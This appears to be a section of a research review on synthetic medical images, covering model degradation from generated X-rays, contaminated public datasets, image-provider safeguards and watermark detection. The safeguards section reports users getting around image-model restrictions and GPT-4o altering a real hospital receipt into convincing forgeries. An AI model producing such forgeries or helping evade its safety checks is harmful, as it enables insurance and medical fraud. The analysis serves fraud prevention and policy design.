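*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison for chest X-rays. The researchers trained some classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and others on 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested all of them on the same 500 real X-rays. The classifiers trained on synthetic images did worse on most conditions. Their AUROC was 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for both fractures and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

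These figures are rough, because the 500 test images probably included few fractures. Rarity also can't explain the whole loss, since a classifier found effusion in 58% of the real X-rays used to train the generator. He and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images lacked fine anatomical detail, which is plausible for a small diffusion model that worked at 128 by 128 pixels. Labelling errors may also have contributed, because the generator took no instructions about disease and another program presumably labelled its images.

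In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), researchers replaced a growing share of the real embryo images used for training with synthetic ones. Accuracy fell significantly when the synthetic share exceeded 60%, whichever generator they used. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), classifiers trained on synthetic CT scans to find blood clots in the lungs performed only slightly worse than usual on one collection of real scans, but clearly worse on another.

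Peng and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on 220 X-rays generated by Google's Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, and compared it with classifiers trained on 220 real X-rays. On two collections of real X-rays, the classifier trained on synthetic images had AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.877, compared with 0.845 and 0.908 for those trained on real images. For kidney stones on CT, the AUROCs were 0.711 with synthetic training images and 0.749 with real ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all favoured real images, and the study was not designed to show that the two kinds were equally good. A developer with thousands of real X-rays would also expect a better classifier than 220 images can produce.

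Peng and colleagues first cropped the bottom 30% off the generated X-rays, because the images carried a visible watermark and most showed too much of the body below the chest. Without cropping, AUROC on one of the real collections fell from 0.792 to 0.643. A researcher who believed the images came from a hospital might not think to crop them.

### How rare findings thin out

The damage can build up if developers train each new generator on the previous one's images. In a simulation, He and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,534 real chest X-rays, had it generate the same number of images, trained a new model on those, and continued to the fourth generation. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the generated and real X-rays rose from 22.9 to 115.9, so each generation resembled the real ones less.

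Common findings such as an enlarged heart and effusion kept roughly their original share. Pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) declined markedly, and lung opacity became increasingly rare. The share of images showing men rose from 53% to 70%, and ages clustered around 60. A classifier predicted the disease labels, and presumably the ages and sexes too, so some of the apparent change could come from the classifier's errors on poor images.

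The paper's abstract states that effusions vanish, but they did not vanish from the generated X-rays. The steep losses occurred in separate experiments, in which models were trained to write radiology reports using earlier models' reports.

Rare findings become rarer with each generation of synthetic images because a generator learns most from the examples that appear most often in its training data. With few examples of an unusual disease, it tends to produce the disease less often, or in a form closer to a common one. A generator trained on those images then has fewer and less distinctive examples to learn from.

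As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 500 of 10,000 real X-rays show a rare finding, and every generator produces it 20% less often than it appears in its training data. The table shows how many of each generation's 10,000 images contain the finding.

| Generation | Trained only on the previous generation | Half of the training images real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained on real images) | 400 | 400 |
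| 2 | 320 | 360 |
| 3 | 256 | 344 |
| 4 | 205 | 338 |

If *m* is the share of real images in each later training set,

next share = 0.8 × [*m* × 5% + (1 − *m*) × current share]

With no real images, the share shrinks towards zero. If half the images are real, it settles at about 3.3%, or 333 images, which is still below the original share.

Very rare findings can also disappear by chance. If a finding should appear in three of 10,000 images, even a perfect generator has about a 5% chance of producing none in a batch of that size. A later generator trained only on such a batch would have no examples of the finding to learn from.

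Counting labels can miss a decline in how well a generator reproduces a rare category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator on small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. Between rounds, they deliberately disturbed some of the generated images, which pushed other items into the bag category and blurred the real bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A stable count of effusions, as in He's experiment, is therefore weak evidence that the effusions still look right.

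There is also evidence that generators produce images that are easy to classify. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, used photographs of actors and dummies with simulated injuries. They picked about 50 good synthetic images from each of several generators, including OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, and gave them to classifiers trained on real photographs. The classifiers recognised 11% to 45% more of the injuries in the synthetic images than in comparable real ones. The synthetic images were unrealistically clean, with little dirt or bad lighting. Training a classifier on more such images adds little to what it can already recognise. As training data, no generator's images consistently beat simple distortions of the real photographs.

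### Synthetic X-rays that improved diagnosis

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built RoentGen-v2, a version of RoentGen that accepts a patient's age, sex and race or ethnicity along with the radiologist's findings, and used it to generate 565,154 X-rays with a more even mix of patients than the real data. Other programs checked whether each image matched the requested age, sex and race, and the researchers discarded 9.4% of requests after repeated failures.

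They then trained disease classifiers in several ways, using about 66,000 real X-rays from one American hospital. The table gives the average AUROC on real X-rays from that hospital's collection (MIMIC-CXR) and four other collections.

| Test collection | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
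| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing synthetic and real images raised AUROC by an average of 2.7%, and training on the synthetic images first raised it by 6.5%. These are relative increases, and the larger one corresponds to a rise from about 0.70 to 0.74. A classifier trained first on synthetic images needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000.

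The classifiers also became somewhat fairer. Moroianu and colleagues measured how often each one wrongly reported "no finding" for ill patients, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Training first on synthetic images narrowed the gap between these groups by an average of 19.3%, but large differences remained. The gap between groups defined by age and sex in MIMIC-CXR fell from 61 percentage points to 52. On PadChest, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst groups grew slightly.

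This is strong evidence that synthetic X-rays can help, but weaker evidence that they help with rare diseases. Moroianu et al. kept each disease about as common as in the real data, and they suggest that future work produce extra images of rare diseases. He et al. did not see a similar benefit when they added 4,000 synthetic X-rays to 1,000 real ones. Performance improved slightly on some conditions and got worse on others. Their generator was much cruder and could not produce images of a requested disease or type of patient.

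Results for rare or under-represented cases are promising but smaller in scale. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) reports that synthetic images of four categories of rare gut lesion improved diagnosis. Peng and colleagues trained a program to estimate a patient's age group from ultrasound images of the neck artery, adding images generated by Nano Banana to the real ones. Extra images of the youngest and oldest patients raised AUROC from 0.748 to 0.777 for people aged 44 or under and from 0.790 to 0.814 for those aged 60 or over.

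The generator's images also reflected stereotypes about age. When asked only for an older person's artery, the generator could add large plaques or severe narrowing. A diagnostic model trained on such images might learn to predict disease in every older patient.

### Why labels and proportions matter

Moroianu's classifiers improved when trained on more than eight synthetic X-rays for every real one, while the embryo classifiers got worse once synthetic images made up more than 60% of the training set. The difference is that Moroianu and colleagues kept every real image and trained on them last. Adding synthetic images to the full set of real ones also helped the embryo classifiers.

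The best proportion of synthetic to real training images varies between studies. Moroianu's classifiers trained on both kinds stopped improving at about five synthetic images per real one. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), a program for finding growths in the throat did best with only 10% extra synthetic images. The injury classifiers trained with images from gpt-image-1.5 did best at two synthetic photographs per real one and worst at ten.

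The proportion of real images also matters when developers retrain generators. In He's experiment, including 25% real images did not reduce the distortion in patients' ages, while 75% reduced it by about a quarter. Making five times as many synthetic images barely helped, and the share of men still reached 74%. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a review of medical simulation, recommends keeping the real data, capping the synthetic share, and keeping some real examples out of training.

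Developers need to know which images are synthetic to do any of this. Labels also help when a developer uses synthetic images only to add cases of a rare disease, because the program may then learn to recognise the generator's texture instead of the disease. Adding synthetic images of healthy patients reduces that risk, but a developer who doesn't know that the rare cases are fake has no reason to add them.

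Hidden fakes would probably make up a much smaller share of a dataset than the synthetic images in these experiments. A few hundred decent fakes among 100,000 X-rays would be unlikely to change a program's average accuracy much. When Peng and colleagues replaced 240 real ultrasound images with synthetic ones, average AUROC hardly changed (0.719 before, 0.729 after). But a few hundred fakes could do real harm if they were all labeled as showing a disease with only 100 genuine examples.

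An average can hide that harm. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) therefore advises measuring the effect separately for each diagnosis, on real images held out of training. The paper's method of choosing synthetic images modestly improved one classifier and did not improve another.

### Generated images in the test set

Testing a classifier only on generated images can greatly overstate its performance on real ones. Peng's pneumonia classifier had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.994 on 50 generated X-rays that it had not seen in training, but only 0.792 and 0.877 on the two collections of real X-rays.

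A few fakes can have a large effect when a disease is rare. Suppose a test set has 20 real fractures and 20 generated ones, and a program finds 12 of the real fractures and all the generated ones. Its measured sensitivity is 32 out of 40, or 80%, but its sensitivity for real patients is 60%. A hospital that bought the program would miss 40% of fractures, twice as many as it expected.

Some researchers openly test on a mix of real and synthetic images because they have too few real ones. *CytoDiff* (2025) describes a classifier of blood cells for which some types had as few as 16 real examples. A test set of only real images would have included three or four of such a type, so the researchers added synthetic ones. The classifier trained entirely on synthetic images then scored best, and the paper acknowledges that the test images partly resembled its training data. A mixed test may give a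 more precise estimate than three or four real images can, but that estimate may not reflect how well the classifier works on real images.

Fakes in a test set can also lower a good program's score. If a generator fails to draw the lung nodule named in the label, a program that correctly finds no nodule is scored as wrong. Either way, removing the fakes from the test set corrects the score without retraining the program.

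Real images cause a similar problem when copies appear in both the training and test data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6%) in a public collection of brain tumour MRI had a near-duplicate in the training folder. Ten pairs of duplicates had conflicting diagnoses. A model can classify such test images correctly by memorising their copies, although a good model might have classified many of them correctly anyway.

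A second dataset does not always provide an independent check, because it may share images with the first. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that one popular set of 7,023 brain MRI images contains images from another popular set. Researchers have still used the two as separate datasets.

### Public datasets of unknown origin

The worst documented failures involve datasets from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload data. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes a set of face photographs that researchers used to train a program to detect strokes. The dataset's creator claimed it had 1,024 images of "different patients", but it contained repeated pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and other celebrities, and many people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that a stroke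 does not cause.

*Scientific Reports* published the paper on the stroke program in December 2025 and retracted it in June 2026. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, had told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but according to Retraction Watch, Kaggle removed it only after a dental journal complained about copyright. At least two papers published in 2026 also used the images.

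Barnett and a doctoral student, Alexander Gibson, had already investigated two Kaggle tables of patient data, the stroke table mentioned earlier and one on diabetes. Gibson, White and colleagues describe in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* how widely researchers use the tables despite their unknown origin. The tables contained thousands of duplicated patients and suspiciously few missing values. Researchers had built models on them in 124 papers, and one model was intended for use in an Indonesian hospital. According to QUT (2026), the tables met none of nine standard criteria for documenting the source of data, and journals had retracted seven of the papers.

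Copying makes sources harder to trace. Women in AI, summarising a study of Kaggle, reports 640 copies of a well-known collection of skin images. Some of the most downloaded copies gave no source or licence. *Dataset Collections* (2026) examines a similar problem among 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. When researchers merge datasets on that scale, they often lose track of where each scan came from and which ones overlap. The paper proposes keeping a standard record of sources, known overlaps and removed duplicates with the data.

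None of these cases is known to involve images from a general-purpose generator. The celebrity photographs were real, the patient tables contained no images, and the MRI and skin collections had problems with copying. But the researchers who used the stroke photographs did not notice a picture of Rambo among them, so they would probably not have noticed a convincing fake X-ray.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to describe where their data came from. It considers synthetic data "entirely legitimate" for development and benchmarking, but not as primary evidence for medical research. Barnett's group plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out how common these problems are.

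## What image model providers forbid and block

Image model providers could refuse to generate any X-rays, which would stop some forgeries before an insurer or a researcher had to detect them. OpenAI and Google both check requests and images automatically, but the harm categories in OpenAI's safety documents of April and September 2026, and in Google's guide for developers, do not include medical images. OpenAI forbids fraud, but it seems to rely mostly on users to follow that rule when they make X-rays.

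### Fraud, medical advice and medical images

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anyone who generates an X-ray to support a false claim breaks this rule and may lose access to OpenAI's services. The rule concerns what people do with an image, so a lecturer who makes the same X-ray for students does not break it. The policies contain no rule about making medical images.

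They prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. This covers an app that diagnoses lung disease, but not one that only generates pictures of lungs. OpenAI's *Service terms* also prohibit customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images. A hospital that used this product to check whether an X-ray was fake might break that rule, but the rule doesn't prohibit making a fake.

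A provider can reword its policy without changing its software. OpenAI introduced an earlier version of the advice rule in October 2025. In a briefing titled *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that people could still ask the tools for medical advice, and described the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

With a technical block, the software refuses the request or withholds the image, so the block does not depend on the user's honesty. But the software has to decide whether to block based on the request and any uploaded pictures, before anyone has used the image.

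OpenAI also requires human review when customers automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as insurance and medicine. If an insurer uses an OpenAI model to check claims and the model flags an X-ray as generated, a person must therefore review the claim before it is rejected. This rule is sensible because automated detectors have flagged many real X-rays as fake.

### How OpenAI checks images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in April, describes several checks, any of which can block an image. A classifier screens the request before generation starts. A multimodal model then examines the text and any uploaded images, and examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

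OpenAI tested the checks with requests designed to produce forbidden images. In standard mode the generator made 3,112 images, and an automated grader marked 685 of them as breaking the rules. The check on images caught 598 of the 685 (87.3%) and the check on requests caught 529 (77.2%). The two checks caught mostly the same images, and together they caught 658 and missed 27.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, and only 464 of its 6,944 images broke OpenAI's rules. The checks caught 87.5% of those, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. In both modes, about 99% of attempts ended without a forbidden image reaching the user.

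These rates are a poor guide to how well the checks stop forged X-rays. Gore and nudity are visible in the picture, so the check on images can catch them when the check on requests has missed them. A fake X-ray of a broken wrist looks the same whether it is meant for a lecture or an insurer. Unless OpenAI forbids all realistic X-rays, only the request could reveal the fraud, and a forger has no reason to mention it there.

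According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, Images 2.5, released in September 2026, added a check that analyses uploaded images and the request together to detect malicious edits. This is relevant to medical fraud because a chest X-ray and a description of pneumonia are each harmless alone, but someone who asks the generator to combine them may be planning a false claim. OpenAI gives no examples of the edits this check stops and reports no separate results for it.

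The September document gives results for nine categories of harm. The table shows how often a request designed to break the rules resulted in a forbidden image reaching the user. Flare and Sunburst are the two versions of Images 2.5.

| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% |
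| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 2.54% | 1.69% |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |
| All requests | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

None of the categories is named for medical images, forged documents or false evidence. If OpenAI tested any of these, it most likely counted them under "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", which the document does not define. That category had the highest failure rate for both new models. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of only 245 requests, with six failures for Images 2.0, eight for Flare and seven for Sunburst, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. The "other" category includes fabricated depictions of real people, which might in principle cover an X-ray with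 a claimant's name on it.

The test also counts only violations of OpenAI's policies. If its grader did not classify realistic X-rays as violations, they would count as safe images, and a generator that made them whenever forgers asked could still have a failure rate of zero.

OpenAI released a newer model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, so the figures in the table may not describe the current generator.

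### A block on one subject

OpenAI already blocks some biology content in its image generator. Before releasing Images 2.0, it tried to make the model draw material, such as infographics, that could help a beginner produce dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then wrote a biology policy for images and applied it to everything users upload and everything the model makes.

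OpenAI tested the block on 772 images of this kind. It reports that the results were comparable to those of its similar checks on text, but gives no numbers. In September, OpenAI found that neither version of Images 2.5 reached its threshold for high biological capability, but kept the block as a precaution.

OpenAI could therefore write a similar policy for medical scans. A chest X-ray is probably easier for software to recognise than a dangerous diagram. But the biology block shows only that a medical one is feasible, not that it is a good idea, because accurate instructions for making a toxin are dangerous whoever asks for them, while most uses of an artificial X-ray are harmless.

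### Google, Microsoft and downloadable models

Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, says in its guide that a request to a Gemini image model can fail in two ways. The model may decline, usually with a short written explanation, or a separate filter may block the request or the finished image. The guide lists 13 filter categories, including violence, sexual content, hate, celebrities, children and dangerous content. The list doesn't include medical images or fraud, although some categories, such as "prohibited content", are broad enough to cover almost anything.

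One filter looks for personal information, such as home addresses, in the text of a request. It might stop someone who types a patient's address into a request for a hospital certificate, but apparently not someone who uploads a photograph of the certificate with the address already on it.

All users must also follow Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. The guide gives only a summary of forbidden content, listing seven kinds, so the omission of fraud doesn't mean that Google permits it. The filters are those for developers, and Google may set them differently in the Gemini app.

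Imagen, a separate family of Google image models, can score a request or picture on a dozen topics, such as violence, politics and health. Google chose not to filter content on the health score, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. The choice is understandable, because the score presumably also rises for vitamin advertisements, and blocking X-rays would need a much narrower test. Google warns developers that edited images can deceive people and leaves it largely to them to ensure edits are used responsibly.

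Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* similarly prohibits illegal content and content intended to deceive, and it describes filters on requests and images. It lists violence, nudity, public figures and trademarks as common risks.

None of these checks applies to open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer can forbid fraud in the licence, but has no practical way to see what anyone makes. Cronshaw and Williams used Stable Diffusion to test radiologists. Someone with the skill to train a newer model on a large collection of real X-rays could probably make more convincing fake X-rays than Cronshaw and Williams did, and a block in ChatGPT would not affect them.

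### What people have obtained

The checks did not prevent researchers from making X-rays for experiments on radiologists. Tordjman and colleagues made theirs with GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues got every image they wanted from newer OpenAI and Google models, despite any refusals along the way.

The companies seem to have become more permissive since 2022, when DALL-E 2's filter rejected words such as "bleeding". The filter was presumably aimed at gore and affected medical images by accident. By 2026, Reith and colleagues could generate images of bleeding around the brain with GPT-5, some of them good enough for teaching.

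These researchers' success shows that someone who did not reveal their purpose could get a convincing X-ray. The researchers had honest purposes and none of them set out to measure refusals, so their results do not show how a generator would respond to someone who openly asked for help with a false claim.

OpenAI (2025) warned that GPT-4o's built-in image generator brought new risks. Within days of the generator's release in March 2025, users were sharing documents they had forged with it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1018* records fake restaurant receipts and prescriptions for controlled drugs, and notes that users demonstrated ways around the safety restrictions. The entry relies on two news articles about these demonstrations and is not evidence that a pharmacist accepted a forged prescription.

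Asia Business Daily's *Insurance Fraud Combined with AI* describes an April 2025 test in which a South Korean journalist uploaded a genuine hospital receipt, already used in an earlier insurance claim, and asked GPT-4o for altered versions. It produced three within a minute. Some of the Korean text was garbled, but the numbers, official seals and QR codes were almost perfect copies. When asked, GPT-4o also added stains and creases to make the paper look used.

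Anyone who read these receipts would have known from the garbled text that they were fake, and a QR code that looks right may not work. Insurers were still worried. Ham Yongho, who leads a claims investigation centre at Samsung Fire & Marine Insurance, told the newspaper that forged receipts and certificates were surging and that privacy rules made them hard to catch. Choi Yujin of Hanwha Life complained that regulations kept insurers from using outside technology to test their defences.

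OpenAI has changed its safeguards several times since then, so these tests do not show what ChatGPT would do today. The Busan court cases are better evidence that the problem lasted, because the man who forged sick notes during his compulsory service was still using them in March 2026. But he had probably stopped before Images 2.0 came out in April.

Newer evaluations cover image generators more broadly. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, an independent evaluation from January 2026, includes Nano Banana Pro, the Google model that Wang and colleagues used. The report describes jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, as a persistent weakness of advanced models. Jailbreaks could presumably get around a block on medical images too.

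A journalist who repeated the receipt test now might break OpenAI's rules, which forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards. The company has good reason to stop people from probing its defences under the pretext of research, but the ban on testing also makes it harder for outsiders to find out which forgeries the generator will produce. OpenAI could make up for this by adding forged medical records to the categories it tests and reports on.

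### The argument over a block

Few people need a realistic fake X-ray. Students can learn from the large public collections of real ones, and a novelist or patient who wants an illustration can usually use a drawing instead. But fake X-rays could clearly be used for fraud, since radiologists miss many of them and insurance staff would probably miss more. Even an imperfect block would be useful, because consumer tools matter most to people who lack the skills to forge a scan in other ways, and many of them would give up if ChatGPT refused.

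Nobody has documented the fraud that a block on generating X-rays is meant to prevent, which weakens this argument. The known forgers used altered paperwork and ordinary photographs, so the block would not have stopped any of them.

However, it would have hindered much of the research into the danger. Tordjman's and Wang's experiments depended on X-rays from commercial generators, and researchers who train detectors need fresh images each time a company updates its model.

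The benefits for medicine are smaller so far. Peng and colleagues used Google's images to improve a diagnostic model for the youngest and oldest patients. Teaching is a weaker reason, at least for CT and MRI, because the radiologists in Reith's study rejected most of the images. The results will probably get better as the generators improve.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has explicitly forbidden customers to use its models' output to train substitutes for its own products, though it allows research and evaluation that respect this limit. The ban might cover using its images to train a rival X-ray generator, but it is unlikely to cover training a program that detects pneumonia.

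The hardest problem in designing a block is that a lecturer and a forger can send exactly the same request. Asking users why they want the image would only lead the forger to lie. The provider therefore has to allow realistic X-rays for everyone or refuse them to nearly everyone. A clumsy filter would also block requests for harmless images, such as a skeleton for a Halloween poster.

Blocking harmless images by mistake is a serious risk at this scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If a medical filter wrongly blocked one harmless image in 10,000, it would block 400,000 a week. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, it measured wrongly refused requests as well as harmful images. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate of wrong refusals, so they do not show how much the existing checks hinder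 honest users.

A narrower block would make more sense, and the best place to start is with requests to change the dates, diagnosis or charges on a photographed medical document. The purpose of such a request is far clearer than that of a request for an X-ray, because a patient with a wrong date on a certificate should ask the hospital to correct it. Some edits are legitimate, such as translating a certificate or hiding the patient's name before sharing it, but software could allow those and still block a change that lengthens a hospital stay. This block would also address the kind of forgery that courts have seen.

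The next candidate for blocking is adding a disease to an uploaded X-ray. Wang's radiologists found these edits harder to recognise than X-rays made from text alone, and the edits have few legitimate uses outside teaching and research. gpt-image-2 seemed to redraw the whole X-ray, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the newer model as better at changing only what the user asks for. OpenAI's examples concern subjects such as products and people. If the improvement carries over to scans, edits would preserve the patient's own ribs more exactly, and comparison with an older X-ray would be less likely to expose the forgery.

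Refusing to generate X-rays from text alone is the least justified restriction, because it would affect the largest number of honest users and block the fakes that radiologists recognise most easily.

### Labels, verified access and monitoring

A provider could also make the X-ray but print a visible label on it. A lecturer could use an image with the word "artificial" across it almost as well as an unlabelled one, but a forger would have to remove the label first. Peng and colleagues removed Nano Banana's visible watermark by cropping the X-rays. A label across the lungs or the broken bone would take more work to remove, probably with a second image editor. That editor could refuse to erase such labels, although an open-weight model would not.

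Careless forgers may not try to remove a visible watermark. A man in Cicero, New York, left the Meta AI watermark on his picture of a damaged car. A claims handler can see such a watermark without special software, unlike the invisible marks that OpenAI and Google also add to their images.

Labels would be a problem in training data, because a diagnostic program might learn to detect the label instead of the disease. Researchers would need unlabelled images, which providers could offer through verified access. The Stanford group already does something like this with RoentGen, which it shares only with researchers who have signed an agreement and taken a course. OpenAI also has a procedure for granting approved partners exceptions to its rules, case by case and with conditions on their use. It describes this mainly in connection with national security, but hospitals and universities could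 be given exceptions the same way.

Verified access would be slow, and it would favour well-known institutions over a lone teacher or a small clinic. It would also not stop a dishonest insider, and some of the largest medical frauds have involved hospitals. Requiring it for unlabelled fakes still seems reasonable, provided everyone else can have labelled ones.

Account monitoring takes effect after an image has been generated. When OpenAI launched Images 2.0, it stressed that it would keep monitoring how people used the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes banning accounts tied to scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT to write scripts, translate and impersonate people.

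Such networks leave many traces. The man who forged 41 certificates would have left some too, because honest patients rarely edit one sick note after another. Someone who makes one X-ray for one claim leaves hardly any, and the insurer may have paid by the time a reviewer notices the image. Closing the account then can help recover the money only if the provider also keeps a record that investigators can obtain.

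Monitoring also reduces patients' privacy. People upload their own scans and test results to chatbots to understand them, and a system for detecting forgers has to examine those records too. OpenAI's software already checks every picture that users upload to its image generator. Sending more of these pictures to human reviewers would expose many honest people's medical details to find a few forgers, so reviewers should probably look only at accounts that repeatedly alter medical documents or add diseases to scans.

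## Marks on generated images and signatures on real scans

A provider that lets someone generate an X-ray can at least mark the file as artificial. OpenAI and Google do this with a signed record attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the pixels. Hospitals could also sign their real scans, so that anyone could check where a scan came from and whether someone has changed it since.

Billions of generated images already carry marks, but a forger can avoid them by using a generator that adds none. Signatures on real scans would work against fakes from any generator, including edited X-rays of the claimant, but there is little sign that hospitals use them.

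### C2PA metadata and SynthID

C2PA is a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. A C2PA record can state which company issued it, which model made the picture, and when. The company signs the record with a secret key, so software can detect changes to the record. OpenAI began attaching these records to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

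An intact record could settle a case, for example if a claimant says that a hospital took an X-ray in March but the file contains a valid record that an OpenAI model generated it in July. But the record is stored separately from the pixels in the file, so a screenshot doesn't copy it. OpenAI warns that uploading, resizing or converting a file can also destroy the record.

SynthID, which Google developed, is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels themselves. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that learn together. An encoder adds the pattern to a finished picture, and a decoder judges whether a picture contains it. During training, the developers distort the images before the decoder receives them, so that the pattern learns to survive ordinary handling. The training goal is roughly to

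minimise: the decoder's average error on marked and unmarked images after random distortions

subject to: perceived difference between the original and the marked image ≤ ε

A larger ε allows a more robust pattern, but people may notice it. The pattern can also carry a short message, which Google can use to tell models or users apart.

By October 2025, Google was adding SynthID watermarks to all its generated images and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. In November 2025, it started attaching C2PA records to images from Nano Banana Pro. OpenAI added SynthID in May 2026 to images from ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex, and its developer API. The ChatGPT X-rays in Tordjman's experiment and the forged certificates in the Busan cases were all made before then, so none would have had the watermark from OpenAI.

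### What survives a screenshot or compression

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common kinds of change, including noise, overlays, and changes to colour, and set the decoder to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. The decoder found the watermark in 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each change was random, and in 99.72% when each change was at its harshest. The best competing method found 83.4% under the harshest changes. In the hardest test, which combined several harsh changes, SynthID-O's decoder found 98.1%.

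The combined test is the most relevant one for a picture that a claimant has captured from a screen, cropped and sent through a messaging app, because that picture has also been changed several times. The result suggests that SynthID would usually survive. OpenAI also expects the watermark to survive screenshots better than metadata does, but doesn't promise that it always will.

It is less certain how well the watermark works on scans. The test used everyday photographs. Gowal and colleagues list black-and-white pictures and slow gradients among the difficult cases, because the pattern can be easier to see or destroy in them. A chest X-ray has no colour and large areas of smooth grey. The robustness test also covered ordinary changes rather than determined attempts to remove the watermark. Google's researchers consider perfect security impossible and aim to make such attempts difficult and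 expensive.

If the results did carry over to X-rays, a watermark check would be far more useful to an insurer than a radiologist's judgment. If all 100 fakes among the insurer's 10,000 X-rays came from generators that use SynthID, the check would find nearly all of them and wrongly flag about ten real X-rays. About 91% of its flags would be right, compared with under 6% for Wang's radiologists. If only 20 of the 100 fakes had a watermark, about two-thirds of the flags would still be right, but the check would miss the other 80 fakes.

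Even a correct flag does not prove fraud. A patient might ask ChatGPT to straighten a crooked photograph of a real X-ray, and the new file could then carry OpenAI's marks. The insurer should respond to a flag by asking for the original.

### Who can check, and why a missing mark proves little

Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's checking page, which looks for both kinds of mark. Since July 2026, developers have also been able to build the check into their own software, such as a claims system. OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists PNG, JPEG and WebP as the formats the developer version accepts. DICOM is not listed, so a hospital would have to convert a scan first.

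These checks also raise a privacy problem. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep none of their data, but that arrangement does not cover the checks. An insurer should find out what happens to a patient's X-ray before sending it.

OpenAI's check finds only OpenAI's marks. Google first opened its own checking service only to selected testers, and later let Gemini app users ask whether Google's tools had made a picture. An insurer who wants to rule out both companies' generators therefore has to check twice, and many other generators add no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* also criticizes OpenAI's measures for doing nothing about images from less scrupulous sources.

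An X-ray without a generator's mark could be a genuine scan, a fake from another company's model, an old fake, or one whose marks have been lost. Suppose an insurer has 100 suspicious X-rays, 30 of them fake, and half of the fakes have a mark that the check can find. The check finds those 15, leaving 85 X-rays, of which 15, or about 18%, are fake. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that an X-ray is fake from 30% to about 18%, which is not nearly enough to clear anyone. If forgers learn which generators to avoid, a clean result will be even weaker evidence.

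An insurer's claims website that shrinks or converts every upload may destroy the C2PA record before anyone has looked at it, so the site should keep the original files.

### What the law requires

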